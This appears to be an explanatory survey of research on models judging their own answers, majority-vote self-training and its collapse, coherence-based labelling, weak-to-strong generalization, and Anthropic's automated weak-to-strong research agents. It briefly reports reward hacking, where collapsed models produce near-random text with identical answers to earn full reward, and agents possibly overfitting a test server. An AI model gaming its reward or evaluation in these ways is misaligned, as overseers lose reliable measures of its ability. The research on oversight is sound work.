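### How the gap varied with size and task

Song and colleagues measured the gap for models that had only been pretrained. The table shows four sizes of Qwen2. The models scored their own answers in slightly different ways on the three tasks. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

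| Parameters | School maths: accuracy | School maths: gap | School maths: relative gap | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 0.3 | 17.0 |

In mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. The relative gap generally grew with pretraining compute, but in the older Qwen1.5 family it was smaller for the 7B model (5.5%) than for the 4B model (6.9%).

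A model gains nothing by judging its own trivia answers, because if it doesn't know a fact, it can't recognise it either. Judging should help much more with Sudoku, since checking a filled grid is much easier than filling it. But only the largest models benefited, because a task that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check. The 72B model's filtered answers were about three times as accurate as its unfiltered ones.

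Song and colleagues also had models judge each other. The gap grew when a more capable judge was paired with the same generator, and shrank when a more capable generator was paired with the same judge. A small judge did not always help a large generator. The gap shrinks partly because a better generator makes fewer errors to filter out, but the researchers also attribute the decline to errors that are harder to detect.

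Repeating the process on school mathematics with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds. The gap shrank about as quickly for larger models as for smaller ones. The 7B and 14B models improved more in the first round than the gap predicted, but only because they learned to put their answers in the required format.

The 7B model's answers also became less varied. After several rounds, it was more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many. It had stopped producing some rare correct answers. This also happened when the 72B model was the judge, but not when answers were filtered by checking them against the correct ones, so the loss came from wrong verdicts.

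### Rewarding agreement

A model can also judge its answers without scoring them. In majority-vote training, it solves the same problem many times, treats the most common final answer as correct, and receives a reward for every solution that reaches it. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt. *SeRL* (2025) describes the aim as making a single attempt as accurate as a vote. *TTRL* (2025), which trained models on the unlabelled test problems themselves, reported accuracy above that level.

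Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared rewards based on majority voting with rewards based on correct answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with 32 attempts per problem and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. Majority voting roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak with each of three training sets. With two of the sets, this peak matched the one reached by training on correct answers.

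On the third, a collection of about 17,000 hard problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept producing slow gains. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned the full reward because all 32 attempts at a problem gave the same answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DAPO, using either majority voting or one of four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five methods, and majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. A reward that multiplied the probabilities of all the words made answers shorter and shorter, and two rewards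 for low uncertainty led to repetition. With every stabilising setting combined, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

### Why agreement stops being evidence

He and colleagues calculate what happens if training fully optimises one round of votes. If a share p of the model's answers match the majority, the new share is

p′ = p × e^(1/λ) / (p × e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With λ = 1, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real updates are smaller but push in the same direction. The formula contains no term for whether the answer is right. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update increases its share, the model ends up giving only the answer that led at the start. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

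Agreement between a model's attempts is informative at first because training has not yet rewarded them for matching. Suppose that before training, nine in ten attempts give the same answer on 60% of the problems where the majority answer is right, but on only 10% of those where it is wrong. That much agreement multiplies the odds that the majority answer is right by six. Once training has rewarded agreement for long enough, nine in ten attempts agree on nearly every problem, whether the majority is right or wrong. The factor then falls to about one, so agreement no longer helps to identify right answers.

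The model rarely corrected itself when trained on single problems. He et al. trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

But accuracy on other problems can improve even when the votes are wrong. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost all the initial majority answers were wrong, and the model still got better at competition problems it had not trained on. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in the direction of the errors across a batch of problems. If the errors don't share a direction, they should largely cancel, while any useful habits common to the problems add up. The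 paper also says that the question of when training without labels works "remains unsettled".

The number of training problems also matters. Over 600 steps, training sets of 32 or 128 problems never caused a collapse, while sets of 512 or more did. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. The method is therefore fairly safe for adapting a model to a short test, but it may not help. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when a 7B model trained on one year's competition problems, agreement rose much faster than it did in training with correct answers, but accuracy did not improve to match.

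Many researchers have tried to make the vote more reliable, for example by discarding uncertain majorities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview, points out that even with these safeguards, the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an outside check, which can overturn a common wrong answer before it becomes more common.

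He and colleagues had more success when the model checked its answers instead of counting them. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters wrote an expression and then judged whether it hit the target. After about 200 steps, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own mistakes, but they later recovered. True accuracy kept rising. The judge was no more capable than in the voting experiments, but it could redo a short calculation, whose result doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer. The base 1.7B model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

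### Replacing human labels with consistency

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for consistency across many questions instead of across repeated answers to one. Their method, internal coherence maximization, takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and searches for the true-or-false labels that maximise

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

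For each claim, the model reads all the other claims with their labels and gives a probability for that claim's label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. A contradiction occurs, for example, when two different answers to the same problem are both labeled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

For example, four claims could be labelled true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, there are four possible labellings. The labelling that favours honesty and correct code scores highest, because a model that has learned what "harmless" means can best predict each of its labels from the others.

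The search usually starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise U and sometimes accepts a change that lowers it, though it does this less often as the search goes on. The model then trains on the finished labels. The table shows the test accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on labels from different sources.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
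|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a misconception? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

For the third task, each reference label was a single crowdworker's choice, and the test used the majority view of four people. The model's own labels beat the crowdworkers' labels on that task and came within about a point of the correct labels on the others. Human annotators were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts, where the correct answers came from the bloggers' own profiles. A model can therefore train itself to do a task that its human judges do badly, if it already has the ability.

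When Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the model's own, the results were worse, so the models were not merely tolerating noise. They suspect that the model's own labels fit its existing concept of correctness better. They couldn't rule out that the benchmarks were in Llama's pretraining data.

In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used a version of the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two scored about equally on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from the reward model of Claude 4 Opus, a related model, so they are weaker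 evidence than an independent human comparison.

This kind of consistency avoids the feedback loop that ruins majority voting, because the model doesn't change while the search chooses labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why it can work: the most coherent labels have the shortest description under a pretrained model, and preferring them guards against overfitting. A generator can still overoptimize a reward model trained on these labels, as it can any other.

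Coherence also doesn't guarantee that the model has found the concept a developer wants. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and its accuracy was no better than chance. Its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun, and making its answers consistent couldn't reveal the developer's preference. They therefore still want people to write the principles that a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended.

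## Weak labels for a strong model: the GPT-2 and GPT-4 experiments

Consistency can bring out what a model already knows, but a developer still has to tell the model which of its concepts to apply. On a hard task, whoever supplies that information may be less capable than the model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much of a strong model's ability such a supervisor can bring out. They wanted to know whether people could one day train models far more capable than themselves. No such models existed, so they used a small language model in place of the person and a much larger one in place of the future model.

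The small model, called the weak supervisor, acts as the judge by labelling examples. The large model, called the student, learns to predict those labels. In most of the experiments the student classifies texts rather than writing them, so training does not push it toward outputs that the supervisor wrongly accepts. The risk is instead that it copies the supervisor's mistakes.

### Three training runs

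Each measurement takes three runs:

1. The researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels for part of the data. It then labels the rest.
2. They fine-tune the large model on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The test accuracy of the three models gives the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

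If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The PGR does not measure the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Scores of 60%, 60.1% and 60.2% would also give a PGR of 0.5.

All the models shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and their pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to about ten million. The capability gap is therefore a ratio of pretraining compute. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself.

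### What happened as the gap widened

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first was 22 language datasets, turned into yes-or-no questions such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model gave the best first move it could find. The third was reward modeling, in which the model predicted which of two answers people had preferred in the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

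| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | fell with a smaller supervisor, rose with a larger student |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | fell in both cases |
| Reward modeling | about 10%, almost never over 20% | little change |

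On the language tasks, training on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap to GPT-4, and labels from the smallest supervisor in the study recovered about a quarter. With the same supervisor, a larger student had a wider gap to close but recovered a larger share of it, so the size of the gap alone does not determine the result. Wang's experiments with language-model judges also suggest this, since the judge's quality mattered more than the generator's strength.

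The chess results were less encouraging. GPT-4's pretraining data already contained many chess games by fairly strong players, and fine-tuning on labels from a much weaker supervisor made some students worse at choosing moves than the same model without any fine-tuning. The PGR does not show this decline because it compares the student with its supervisor, and a student can outperform its supervisor while being worse than it was before fine-tuning.

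Reward modeling, the task closest to preference-based training, had the weakest results. If the supervisor predicts 62% of human choices and the ceiling model 72%, a PGR of 10% puts the student at 63%. Even when the supervisor and student differed little in compute, the student rarely recovered more than a fifth of the gap. The researchers concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people. They did not use these reward models to train a generator, which would also have exposed the reward models to overoptimization.

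### Letting the student disagree

Plain training pulls the student toward every weak label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own verdicts:

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the weak label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own rounded verdict)

Mismatch here means cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from a target. The formula amounts to training on a mixture of two targets. Suppose the supervisor assigns a 30% probability that an answer is correct and the student assigns 80%, which rounds to 100%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%. This target makes the student slightly more confident, whereas training on the supervisor's label alone would pull it down to 30%.

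α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the others, so the weak labels guided early training. The method adjusted the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of the answers in each batch counted as "yes", which matched the balanced datasets. It therefore uses some knowledge of how often each answer is right, and the researchers consider this version practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

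With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, perhaps because a small student's own predictions are not much better than its supervisor's, so relying on them helps little. The confidence term resembles the confidence rewards that made models collapse when they judged their own answers. Here, however, the weak labels kept at least a quarter of the weight, and training lasted only two passes through the data.

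### Intermediate supervisors

In chess, students recovered a good share of small gaps but almost nothing of large ones, so the researchers tried several small steps, a method called bootstrapping. The weakest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for a still larger one.

An invented example shows why training through intermediate models can work. Suppose four models of increasing size would solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of puzzles after training on correct labels. If the smallest teaches the largest directly with a PGR of 5%, the largest reaches 23%. If each model instead teaches the next larger one with a PGR of 40%, the second, third and fourth models reach 28%, 41% and 56%. This assumes that the PGR stays at 40% in the last two steps, where the supervisor is less accurate than it would be after training on correct labels.

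Burns and colleagues also used two intermediate models, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. The students' accuracy levelled off under direct supervision as the gap between supervisor and student grew, but it kept rising with the intermediate steps. In preliminary tests, the method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. The researchers suspect this is because, with the same supervisor, a larger student had recovered a smaller share of the performance gap in chess but not on these other tasks.

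### What helped in reward modeling

Reward modeling results improved when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the answers in the comparison data, both good and bad, without the preference labels. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), the conference version of the paper, suggests that a pretrained model may not naturally represent which of two answers people would prefer, and that training on such answers makes the distinction more prominent. Some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so they could also have shown the student what good answers look like.

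Also stopping training at the best moment brought the PGR to about 30–40%. Finding that moment required correct labels, which a supervisor weaker than the student could not provide. Even with this unrealistic help, most of the gap remained. Anthropic returned to the problem in 2026 with automated experiments.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student trained only on a weaker model's labels can outperform that model if the student already has most of the relevant knowledge and has trouble copying the errors in the labels.

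To test the first condition, Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors for a set of science questions. The students were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. When the supervisor used only some of the activations available to the student, the student could reproduce its verdicts exactly and hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to reach the same accuracy, the student did much better than its labels. Equally accurate supervisors can therefore differ greatly in how much they help a student. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student removed the random errors and ended near the accuracy of the supervisor it could copy.

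The errors of real language models lie somewhere in between. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The researchers suspect that another model's errors are hard for a pretrained model to fit from limited data.

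Evidence for the second condition came from a subset of the language tasks. Before fine-tuning, a simple classifier that read the strong model's final activations and was fitted on correct labels scored 72% on average. After the researchers fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels, a new classifier fitted in the same way scored 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, beyond what the labels themselves contained. In that sense, they did more to bring out something the model had already learned than to teach it something new.

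### A theorem about disagreement

For models that predict numbers, mathematicians have made the first condition exact. A 2024 theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, which Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, discuss, ties the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

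All three terms are average squared differences. The student's and the teacher's errors compare each model's predictions with the truth, and the disagreement compares the two models' predictions with each other.

The theorem assumes that the student has unlimited data and chooses, from all the functions it can represent, the one closest to the teacher's labels. It also assumes that the student can represent the average of any two of these functions, as it can when training changes only the last layer, and that it can represent the true function. The student improves on the teacher only if it can't represent the teacher's function.

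The reason can be pictured geometrically, with each function as a point and the functions the student can represent as the floor of a room. The truth is a point on the floor, and the teacher is a point above the floor. Training moves the student to the point on the floor closest to the teacher, directly below it. Teacher, student and truth then form a right-angled triangle, with the right angle at the student. If the teacher is 0.5 from the truth and 0.3 above the student, the student is 0.4 from the truth. In squared terms, the student's error of 0.16 is the teacher's error of 0.25 minus their disagreement of 0.09.

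Measuring the disagreement doesn't require correct labels, so a developer could in principle estimate the gain without them. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain when the student disagrees because of a bug or too little training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the theorem to a loss that compares output distributions, again under extra assumptions.

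Medvedev and colleagues object that these proofs rely on a student that cannot copy its teacher. Such a student need not be stronger than its teacher and may just have different blind spots. They therefore studied a student that could copy its teacher perfectly.

### Early stopping and the limits of improvement

Their models are random-feature networks, which have two layers. The first layer is random and stays fixed, and training adjusts only the second. The teacher has few units in its first layer and is trained as well as those units allow. The student has far more units, infinitely many in the proofs, and is trained only on the teacher's labels.

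If training runs long enough, this student becomes an exact copy of its teacher. It can do better than the teacher only because it learns some parts of the teacher's function sooner than others. After training time t, it has learned a share of each part equal to

1 − exp(−λt)

where λ is that part's learning speed. Suppose the truth lies in a part with λ = 1 and the teacher's errors in one with λ = 0.01. At t = 5 the student has learned 99% of the truth and only 5% of the errors. By t = 500 it has learned more than 99% of both, and the advantage is gone. If the errors lay in the fast part, stopping early would not remove them.

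Under favourable conditions the student's error falls to about the square of the teacher's. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that it can't fall much further. If the teacher's error is L, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least

(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

They prove a looser limit for bootstrapping, in which each student teaches the next one. The table applies both formulas to three teachers. The PGR column assumes a ceiling model that makes no errors.

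| Teacher's error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR | Lowest possible error after any number of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 91% | 0.003 |

A good teacher's student can remove most of the remaining error, but a teacher that has learned almost nothing can't produce an excellent student, however many intermediate students there are. The proofs cover only these simple networks, and nobody has shown that the same limits apply to language models. Still, it is rare to have a proof that a supervisor can be too weak.

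The advice to stop early also applies to language models. In reward modeling, when the gap was large, the students of Burns and colleagues often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the data once. This resembled overoptimization but had a different cause, because the student was imitating fixed labels, not searching for high-scoring answers. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. It was also 10 points better than choosing the moment by agreement with held-out weak labels, the only way a real developer could choose it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives the same advice from its error bounds. It adds that the supervisor must be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the labels it gives with 70% confidence should be right.

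### Small models as preference labelers

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, got a much more hopeful result on preferences. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on part of a public dataset of human choices between two answers. They then had it label the remaining pairs and used direct preference optimization to train larger models on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same models on the original human labels for the same pairs. They used a large reward model as the gold standard.

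| Student | Gold score with OPT-125M's labels | Gold score with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |

Students trained on the small model's labels did slightly better at every size, even when they had about a hundred times as many parameters as the labeler. The small model's labels also gave better results for three 7-billion-parameter students from other model families. But when GPT-4 compared the answers on 100 prompts, the two groups of students won about equally often, so it is safer to call the two sets of labels equally good.

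The labeler's size hardly mattered. OPT-1.3B students scored 4.84 with labels from OPT-125M, 4.78 with labels from a model their own size, and 4.91 with labels from Llama-3-8B. Students trained on GPT-4's labels scored 4.52, but GPT-4 was given only written instructions, while Tao and Li had trained the other labelers on human choices.

This result is compatible with the poor reward-modeling results of Burns and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Burns and colleagues counted how many human choices the student could predict. Tao and Li scored the answers the student wrote and compared them with those of a student trained on human labels. Human labels were not a very high standard. When OPT-125M and the human annotator disagreed, the small model's choice was better in nearly half of the cases. A small model that learns the general pattern of many people's choices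 can avoid some of their individual mistakes.

The labeler also judged only pairs from the dataset, never the student's own answers, so a 13-billion-parameter student could not find answers that OPT-125M wrongly preferred. The result shows that a tiny model can capture enough of human preferences to label ordinary answers, much as Gao and colleagues found for small reward models. The experiment did not test whether the same model could judge what the student writes after training.

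### When the preferences change

Reward models often have to score requests and answers unlike their training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore trained supervisor and student on one preference dataset and tested them on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which differ in their prompts, answer styles and annotation methods. The supervisors had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion.

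With plain training, the student beat its supervisor on the original dataset in nine of twelve settings. On the other datasets it was ahead in 22 of 24 comparisons, though often by very little. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback, for example, beat its supervisor by 5.8 points on one other dataset and by 0.6 on another. These figures are better than the paper's title suggests, but the student fell further short of the strong ceiling on the other datasets. It was on average 6.4 percentage points below the ceiling there, compared with only 1.0 on the original dataset.

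Le and colleagues split this second figure into two losses. The transfer loss would remain even if the student had learned from correct labels on the original dataset. The weak-label loss is the additional loss from using the supervisor's labels. Both are in percentage points and averaged over all settings.

| Training method | Transfer loss | Weak-label loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 |
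| Confidence loss | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 |
| Representation anchoring | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 |

Most of the shortfall therefore came from the difference between datasets, where people's preferences don't fully match, and not from the supervisor's weakness. Even a perfect judge of the original dataset would have left the student more than five points behind. The confidence loss, which had worked well on yes-or-no language tasks, made almost no difference here. On the original dataset it did slightly worse than plain training, leaving the student 1.6 points below the ceiling instead of 1.0.

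The last row shows representation anchoring, the method that Le and colleagues propose. It penalises the student when its internal activations for an answer move far from those of an untrained copy of the same model. Like early stopping, it limits how much the weak labels can change the student. In one setting, a Llama student was trained on the dataset HelpSteer3 and tested on another dataset. Anchoring raised its lead over its supervisor from 1.5 to 8.2 points, while early stopping raised it to 3.8. Anchoring did not always help. A Qwen student trained and tested on the same two datasets was still 2.6 points worse than its supervisor.

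The study also shows that a PGR can be misleading when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. One Qwen student had a PGR of 661% because it beat its supervisor by 1.7 points, while the ceiling model beat the same supervisor by less than 0.3. The capability gaps in these experiments were modest, with students only about five to eight times the size of their supervisors. As in the original experiments, nobody used the reward models for reinforcement learning.

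### How well a small model stands in for a person

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their setup may be easier than the real problem. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. Such a model could learn to give the answer a person would give, even when that answer is wrong. Before the experiments, the students had not been trained to imitate small language models, which may be why they copied so few errors.

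The researchers tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked the student for its own, which made imitation trivial. The average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The experiment exaggerates the danger, because a real model would have to work out a person's verdict rather than read it in the prompt. It still shows that the good results depended on errors that were hard to copy. Larger students copied fewer errors in the main experiments, but that is only weak reassurance about human errors, which pretraining teaches a model to predict.

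The second difference is that GPT-4 had probably read simple science questions with their answers, and reviews that stated whether the writer liked the film, whereas a model more capable than any person would have knowledge that nobody had written down. Weak labels might not bring out that knowledge as easily.

Burns and colleagues partly reply with an image-recognition experiment. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to label photographs for two newer models that had learned from unlabeled images.

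| Student | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The students had never seen a category name before, so they could not have learned the answers in pretraining. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that is only latent in a model. But categories such as dogs and cars are easy to see in a picture, and the experiment doesn't show that weak labels would work for something as abstract as whether a plan is safe.

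People also make more mistakes on hard problems than on easy ones, so a developer might train a model only on cases that people can judge reliably. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning models on correct labels for easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, and often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in the training data. On the hardest puzzles, where a weak supervisor would most need the strong model's help, they did no better than without fine-tuning and sometimes slightly worse. In the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test set.

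## Anthropic's 2026 attempts to close the weak-to-strong gap

Burns and colleagues devised their training methods by hand, and on preference tasks most of the gap remained. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had language models search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the single goal of raising the PGR (the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes) for one fixed pair of models. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with eight times as many parameters.

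### The tasks and the human baseline

The models classified text rather than writing it. The PGR included results from two kinds of test, one similar to the training data and one deliberately different.

| Task | Training and similar test | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Which chat reply is better? | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | problems from DAPO-Math-17K | problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
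| Is this program correct? | easier problems from TACO | harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, training on labels drawn from the strong model's own answers, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher. The best result was a PGR of 0.23.

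The nine agents then worked on the chat task for five days, or 800 hours in total. Each had its own workspace and could read the others' findings and code. Each could also send predictions for the test questions to a server, which held the correct labels and returned a PGR. The best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and the total cost was about $18,000.

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

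### Correcting weak labels with Bayes' rule

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often weak labels are wrong in each kind of case. It uses that error rate to combine each label with the strong model's prior prediction.

1. The strong model, before any training, says which of two replies it prefers. It answers under several wordings of the question and with the replies in both orders, so that a habit of favouring the first reply cancels out. The result is a prior, the probability that reply A is better.
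2. The method estimates the teacher's true-positive and false-positive rates. Here these are the probabilities that the teacher picks A when A is better and when B is better. Both rates vary from pair to pair. They depend on the teacher's confidence, the strength and steadiness of the strong model's preference, and whether the two models agree.
3. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the teacher's label into a new probability, the posterior. A further adjustment sharpens the confident posteriors and softens the uncertain ones.
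4. The strong model trains on the posteriors. Its new predictions then replace the old prior, and the method estimates the teacher's error rates and the posteriors again. It does this twice.

Nobody supplies correct labels for step 2. If π is the prior for A, the teacher should pick A with probability

π × (true-positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false-positive rate)

and the method chooses the rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable. Suppose the strong model is almost certain of A on a group of pairs, and the teacher picks A on only 60% of them. The fit then puts the teacher's true-positive rate on such pairs near 60%. In effect, the method grades the teacher against the strong model's opinion, so where the strong model is confidently wrong, the teacher gets the blame.

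The following numbers are invented. The strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. On pairs like this one, the teacher picks B 65% of the time when B is better and 45% of the time when A is better. The posterior for A is

(0.70 × 0.45) / (0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.65) = 0.315 / 0.510 = 62%

Plain training would have pushed the student toward B. The corrected label still favours A, though less strongly than the strong model did on its own. If the student gives A 80% after the first round of training and the teacher's estimated rates stay the same, the posterior rises to 73%.

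The table shows how the result depends on both models. In every row the teacher has picked B.

| Prior for A | Teacher picks B when B is better | Teacher picks B when A is better | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 65% | 45% | 62% |
| 70% | 90% | 15% | 28% |
| 50% | 65% | 45% | 41% |

A reliable teacher overturns the strong model's prior, but random guesses don't change it. If the prior favors no answer, as in the last row, the posterior follows the teacher, so the method corrects none of the teacher's errors.

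### How much the strong model already knew

In the first two rows of that table, the final label comes mainly from the strong model. Most of the other methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail also rely heavily on that model.

| Method | PGR | Main source of information besides the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolutionary search | 0.93 | the strong model's activations and the consistency of its answers |
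| Posterior labels | 0.78 | the strong model's preferences before training |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | whether a weak label fits the strong model's representation of similar examples |
| Confident labels first | 0.68 | the teacher's confidence |
| Learnability smoothing | 0.62 | how quickly the strong model learns each example |

The method in the top row first searches the strong model's activations, without using labels, for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. Such a direction has no sign, so the method uses the weak labels to determine which end means "better". It also uses them to weight the examples and as targets for one pass of training. The last stage uses no labels. It makes small random changes to the model and favours those that produce confident answers that reverse when the two replies swap places. A model that always preferred the longer reply would also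 pass this test, so the method still needs the weak labels to steer it towards the right concept.

This resembles the finding of Burns and colleagues that weak labels bring out what a student has already learned. The teacher's labels indicate roughly which question to answer, and the student supplies most of the answers. Even a very weak teacher could do this, but it could not help a student that lacked the knowledge. Repeating the runs with random labels in place of the teacher's would directly measure how much the teacher contributes.

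The fourth method complicates this account because it never uses the strong model's own judgments. The student trains for two passes on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then three slower passes on all of them. This resembles one of the methods the researchers had tuned by hand, but its PGR was about three times that of their best method. The order of training may matter that much, or the agents may have benefited from checking so many variants against the test.

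### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code. They allowed themselves to tune the settings but not to change the methods.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | lower | 0.75 | below 0 |

The 0.47 on code was still twice the best hand-tuned baseline. The second method made the student worse than its teacher on code. The researchers attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

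Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a helpfulness preference dataset. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes this as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method the agents' most effective. The technical post identifies it as the posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78. Nobody has reported testing the method with a PGR of 0.97 at that scale.

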